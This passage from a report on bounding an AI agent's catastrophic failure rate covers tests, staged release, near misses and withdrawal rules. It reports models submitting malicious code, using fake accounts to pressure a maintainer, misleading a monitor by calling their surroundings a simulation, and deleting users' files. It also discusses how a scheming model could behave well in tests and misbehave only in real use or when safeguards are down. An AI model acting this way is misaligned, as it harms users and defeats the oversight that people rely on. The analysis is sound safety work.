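In a test, b may be close to one. In these incidents, models seem to have behaved worse when they recognized a test, using the label "simulation" as an excuse for harmful actions. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, which makes the test rate too low.

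A bad test result still matters if the model knew the test wasn't real, because b isn't zero in real use. Suppose the cloud agent mistakes a live system for a test copy in one task in 10,000, and deletes data in one of every 1,000 such tasks. Those cases alone give a probability of 10^-7, equal to its entire target.

A separate incident is also a reason not to dismiss such results. In July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even in cases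 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

It is harder to tell whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke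 harm.

The false claim of a simulation also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterward. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. In the cloud company's terms, this is a common-cause failure, because the same reasoning accompanied the attack and misled the monitor.

### Misbehavior saved for real use

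Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. A model that had such goals or tried to evade oversight could be a much harder problem, because it might behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test and misbehave only in real use. If it always recognized tests, 30 million clean test tasks, or any larger number, would be no evidence of how it would behave in use.

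The Alignment Research Center replies that even a model that is extremely good at recognizing tests would probably make occasional mistakes, so it would be more likely than a harmless model to behave catastrophically in tests, even if the probability were tiny. Let e be the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use, and let a be the probability per task that it takes a catastrophic action when it thinks the task is real. Its failure rate is then e × a in tests and about a in use. Thirty million tests without a catastrophic action show that e × a is at most about 10^-7, so a is at most about 10^-7 / e.

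| Tests mistaken for real use | Bound on the rate in use | Catastrophic actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10^-7 | 1 |
| 10% | 10^-6 | 10 |
| 1% | 10^-5 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10^-3 | 10,000 |

So tests without failures do put an upper bound on the probability of deliberate misbehavior, but the bound is weak if the model rarely mistakes a test for real use. The Center hopes to do better by estimating e × a without having to observe a failure, although its methods don't yet work on large models. It also argues that the estimate needn't be accurate. In its main example, an engineering assistant suggests a doomsday device. A harmless model would hardly ever do that by accident, so even a very small probability of it would be suspicious.

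This part of the reply is less convincing for the cloud agent, because a harmless agent can delete a database by mistake with a single command. If such accidents happen at a rate of 10^-8 and e × a is 10^-10, even a perfect estimate of the total would look normal.

### How often models mistake tests for real use

The reply depends mainly on e not being too small, and there is now some evidence about this. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognized between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. It mistook only about 0.01% of the records from tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, for real use. A model that accurate would be in the last row of the table.

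By contrast, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. About 95% of the replays passed as real, so e would be close to one and the bound would be nearly as strong as for a model that couldn't recognize tests at all. This result is the best support so far for the Center's reply and a strong reason for the cloud company to build its tests from real tasks.

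But these figures come from a model that had to guess whether each record came from a test or from real use. A model that misbehaved only in real use could wait until it was nearly certain it wasn't being tested. With 10 million tasks a year, the cloud agent could behave well on 99.99% of them and still misbehave on 1,000. Whether tests could catch this depends on how many of them look as real as the most convincing real tasks, which an average over all records doesn't measure.

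The Alignment Research Center concedes that a model might wait for an input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve one day. In this extreme case, e is zero. The Center also concedes that a model might choose a catastrophic action that the grader has no chance of recognizing. The test would then look clean even if the model had mistaken it for real use.

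Current models seem to act on their recognition of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. The figure therefore supports the worry that tests are unrepresentative, but it isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything.

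The Anthropic incidents show that models can badly misjudge whether a situation is real. But Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a simulation, while the reply depends on models mistaking tests for real situations. If models tend to think their surroundings are simulated, e will be low in artificial tests.

The cloud company therefore needs a separate estimate for deliberate misbehavior. Suppose it releases one new version a year, estimates a 1% chance that each version is waiting for an opportunity to destroy one customer's data, and withdraws the version after the first attempt. If the safeguards miss 1% of attempts, the company should expect 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 such losses a year, a hundredth of its limit. But if the model waits until the safeguards are down, the company should expect 0.01 losses a year, which equals the limit. Tests that find no misbehavior can't establish the 1% figure.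 The company can, however, make it harder for the agent to find a time when the safeguards are down by hiding the state of its backups.

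## Releasing in stages and revising the estimate

Tests can't show for certain how the cloud agent will behave in real use, so the company has to gather some of the evidence after release, when a failure can destroy a customer's data. It can limit the harm by starting with a few customers and adding more only as the evidence improves.

### How large the next stage may be

Suppose the agent completes a million real tasks without a catastrophic action, which takes about five weeks at its full workload. By the rule of three, the 95% bound on its rate is then 3 × 10^-6 per task. If each stage may add at most 0.01 expected catastrophic events and there are no safeguards, the next stage may hold

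0.01 / (3 × 10^-6) ≈ 3,300 tasks,

or about three hours of work. With independent safeguards that miss one catastrophic action in 100, it may hold about 330,000 tasks. If common causes raise the share of missed actions to 6%, the number falls to about 56,000.

Without safeguards, each stage can be only 1/300 as large as all earlier use combined, so the company would need over 200 stages to double its total use. With the independent safeguards, each stage can be a third as large as all earlier use, and eight stages take the total from one million tasks to ten million.

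The limits for the eight stages, 0.01 expected events each, add up to 0.08, which is eight times the yearly limit. However, the company would stop the release at the first catastrophic action, even one that a safeguard caught. If it could stop instantly, the whole release would include at most one such action, and the expected number of events would be at most 0.01 whatever the agent's true rate. In practice, other copies of the agent keep working until somebody notices. Small stages also limit the damage during that delay, because a faulty version running for ten of the 1,000 customers can destroy only those ten customers' data.

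A stage also has to last long enough for delayed damage to appear. The agent would finish 330,000 tasks in 12 days, but backups that expire after three weeks would not yet be lost.

### Confidence from past safe operation

The bound of 3 × 10^-6 leaves out whatever the company knew about the agent before release. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to include such knowledge when a fleet of self-driving vehicles grows. The paper calculates the probability that the fleet will complete a given amount of further operation without an accident. This probability is easier to establish than a very low failure rate and closer to what an operator has to decide.

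In the simplest version, an assessor states only the prior probability P that the system can never fail. Suppose the system has completed T tasks without a failure and now has to complete another kT. If its failure rate is q when it isn't perfect, it succeeds with probability

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T).

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is high enough to make a failure in the next stage likely, but low enough to make the absence of failures so far plausible.

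| Length of next stage | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of past operation | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to past operation | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times past operation | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times past operation | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record adds almost nothing when the next stage is 100 times as long as all past operation, because the assessor needs nearly as much confidence beforehand as the method produces. The record adds much more when the next stage is only modestly long. An assessor who starts out 82% sure that the system can't fail can be 95% sure of no accidents in a stage equal in length to all past operation, and can repeat this after every clean stage. The chance of a failure at any point in the process is at most 18%, the prior probability that the system can fail.

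These ratios refer to the amount of operation rather than time. If use grows steadily from zero, the company will double its first year's total in only five more months, and will then have to decide again.

A language model almost certainly doesn't have a failure rate of exactly zero, so Bishop and colleagues also allow the claim that the rate is below some very small number, as long as a rate that small adds little risk over the period in question. A rate of 10^-8 gives the cloud agent a negligible 0.1% chance of a catastrophic action in 100,000 tasks, but an almost 10% chance in a year. The method therefore suits the first weeks of a release, provided the agent and its tasks stay the same. It can't establish a rate of 10^-9, and a single failure removes the confidence gained from the clean record.

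At the start of a release, the chance that the safety claim is wrong matters more than the number in the claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose assessors are 99% sure that its failure probability is at most 10^-9, but accept that it could be as high as 10^-3 if they are wrong. The probability of failure on the next task is then at most

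0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5.

In a talk, Strigini (2025) recommended preparing backup claims that would still hold if the main claim were wrong. If the assessors could be 90% sure that the rate would be at most 10^-5 even if the main claim were wrong, the result would fall to about 10^-6.

Clean operation gradually rules out the worst case. Suppose the cloud company's engineers start out 90% confident that the agent's rate is at most 10^-8 and assume nothing about the other 10%. After a million clean tasks, the highest average rate consistent with their view is about 4.9 × 10^-8. Even without safeguards, the next stage could include about 200,000 tasks instead of 3,300. Nearly all of that difference comes from the engineers' initial 90% confidence, so they should be able to defend it.

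### Learning from near misses

Waiting for catastrophes is a poor way to monitor the agent. If it destroyed a customer's data once every ten years on average, ten times as often as the limit allows, the company would still have a 90% chance of seeing no loss in the first year and a 37% chance of none in ten years. Near misses, in which a safeguard stops or reverses a catastrophic action, provide evidence much sooner, because an agent at ten times its target would take about ten catastrophic actions a year.

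*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a law professor who asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which were recovered only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to the production server deleted the edit, and the show couldn't air. Such reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the similar tasks that went well.

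The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has systematically studied near misses since 1979. It uses the term "accident precursors" for events that form part of a path to severe core damage. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), analysts went through about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They placed each on an event tree and estimated the probability that the remaining protections would have failed too. From these probabilities they estimated 2.3 × 10^-3 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, 23 times the later American limit of 10^-4. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 1.6 × 10^-4.

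According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is generally a precursor if it involves a probability of core damage of at least 10^-6. A precursor is "important" at 10^-4 or above and "significant" at 10^-3 or above. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them closely. They identified ten precursors that year (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

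The cloud company could score its own near misses the same way. In the earlier event tree, the permission check and the backup each fail one time in ten. A destructive command that the check blocks scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and one that gets past the check but is reversed using the backup scores 0.1. The company could use these scores to decide which near misses to investigate first. Adding them up would overestimate the yearly losses, by almost a factor of two here, because blocked commands add to the total even though the check prevented any loss.

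Someone also has to establish whether a blocked command would have destroyed data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* discusses the same difficulty with automatic braking, since a safe stop doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to work out from the logs what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, while the cloud company can run the blocked command on a copy of the system. The paper also finds that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors use them cautiously.

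### When near misses mislead

Frequent small failures may have different causes from rare large ones. According to Hunter, two of the 74 nuclear precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. Both began with a loss of outside power, while the most frequent equipment failures involved emergency diesel generators and high-pressure cooling systems. A regulator who only counted precursors would have learned little about most of the risk. The generator failures are still relevant, because a plant needs its generators when outside power fails. For the cloud agent, a deletion command aimed at the wrong database is similarly relevant, but a misnamed server probably isn't.

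Common-cause failures are a more serious problem because they may produce no near misses. In the earlier example, where 5% of catastrophic actions had a cause that also defeated the safeguards, a company that judged its safeguards by the other 95% would expect only about a sixth of the actual losses. A model that waits until the safeguards are down to misbehave would also produce no near misses.

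The number of recorded near misses also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Eight of the ten nuclear precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. In March 2026, after a review that included precursor events, the NRC voted to scale back its inspection program, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that this and related changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The number of recorded precursors could now fall even if the plants become no safer.

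Sattison attributes the program's data to a legal duty to report, inspectors stationed at every plant and severe penalties for failing to report. The program also needs mature models of how accidents develop. The cloud company can require reports within its own service, but AI developers don't have comparable models of how agents cause disasters.

### What earlier evidence is still worth

Giving the agent new tools, new users or more autonomy invalidates the estimate, just as retraining the model does. A new tool can give the same model new ways to destroy data, and new users bring tasks that nobody tested. With more autonomy, the agent may no longer wait for a person to confirm deletions, so the safeguards miss more of its mistakes even if it doesn't make more of them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the capabilities of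 the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and connected tools.

Discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful, though old evidence may count for much less than new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. An assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% sure that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to know whether the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

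After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the previous winter raise the figure to 89.9%, which is the same effect as only about 120 more summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it doesn't remove the doubt about how winter compares with summer. The car itself doesn't change in this example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

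For a retrained cloud agent, the company could start with the same kind of calculation as for a doubtful safety claim. Suppose the old version's rate was at most 10^-7, and the engineers are 95% sure that the new version is no worse but think it could otherwise be as bad as 10^-5. The average is then at most

0.95 × 10^-7 + 0.05 × 10^-5 ≈ 6 × 10^-7,

six times the target. With safeguards that miss 1%, the new version's first stage could hold about 1.7 million tasks, compared with 10 million for the old version. To justify the 95%, the company would have to compare the two versions on the same tasks, especially dangerous ones.

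### When to withdraw the agent

A company that withdraws its agent after the first catastrophic action will sometimes withdraw one that meets its target. Bishop and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a system whose failure rate is exactly the required 10^-r has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first 10^(r−1) uses. For the cloud agent, whose target is 10^-7, those are the first million tasks. A 10% false-alarm rate seems acceptable early on, when a failure is also strong evidence of a flaw. Over a full year, the rule's false-alarm rate would be 63%.

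The company could instead withdraw the agent only after several catastrophic actions within 10 million tasks, counting those that safeguards caught. The table gives the probability of withdrawal for four true failure rates, assuming independent failures.

| Withdraw after | Rate 10^-8 | Rate 10^-7 (the target) | Rate 5 × 10^-7 | Rate 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 9.5% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
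| 2 actions | 0.5% | 26% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 3 actions | 0.02% | 8% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 4 actions | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 73% | 99% |

Waiting for the fourth action gives few false alarms and still catches nearly every agent at ten times the target, though it misses about a quarter of those at five times the target. If the company starts a new count every year, an agent that stays exactly at its target has a 17% chance of causing at least one false alarm in ten years.

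A single irreversible loss should be enough to withdraw the agent. If the agent's true rate is at the limit of 0.01 events a year, this rule has only a 1% chance each year of withdrawing it wrongly.

### A release statement for the cloud agent

The company should also decide in advance when its estimate expires. Kläs and colleagues count every use outside the tested conditions as a failure, and let the share of such uses grow over time. That is too strict for the cloud agent, because one unfamiliar task in 10 million would be enough to reach its target failure rate. If the agent instead takes a catastrophic action on at most one in 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, and their share of all tasks grows by one in 100,000 each month, the failure rate rises by up to 10^-8 per month. A rate of at most 5 × 10^-8 at release could then reach the target after five months.

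The statement below combines two 95% bounds, one for the agent and one for its safeguards, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | The irreversible destruction of a customer's production data. A deletion that a backup reverses is a near miss. |
| Exposure | About 4.2 million tasks that 1,000 customers submit between January 1 and May 31, 2027. |
| Target | At most 10^-7 catastrophic actions per task, to keep events within the limit of 10^-9 per task. |
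| Bound | The agent's rate is at most 5 × 10^-8 at release and 10^-7 at expiry. The safeguards miss at most 1% of catastrophic actions. Events therefore stay at or below 10^-9 per task, with at least 90% confidence. |
| Method | The agent completed 60 million simulated tasks, based on customers' records, without a catastrophic action. The safeguards stopped or reversed all of 300 deliberate deletions on copies of real systems. The agent also completed a million real tasks without a catastrophic action, which alone would support a bound of only 3 × 10^-6. |
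| Assumptions | The simulated tasks are independent and represent real ones, and the agent behaves the same way in both. It does not misbehave deliberately. The safeguards handle its own mistakes as well as they handled the deliberate deletions. If they miss 6% instead, the company could lose a customer's data once in 17 years at the target rate. Unfamiliar tasks increase no faster than the company expects and are no more dangerous than it assumes. |
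| Expiry date | May 31, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, tools, permissions or type of customer. |
| Withdrawal | The company withdraws the agent after one irreversible loss or a second catastrophic action, even if safeguards stop both actions. An agent exactly at its target has about a 7% chance of triggering this rule before the expiry date, and one at ten times the target about 92%. |
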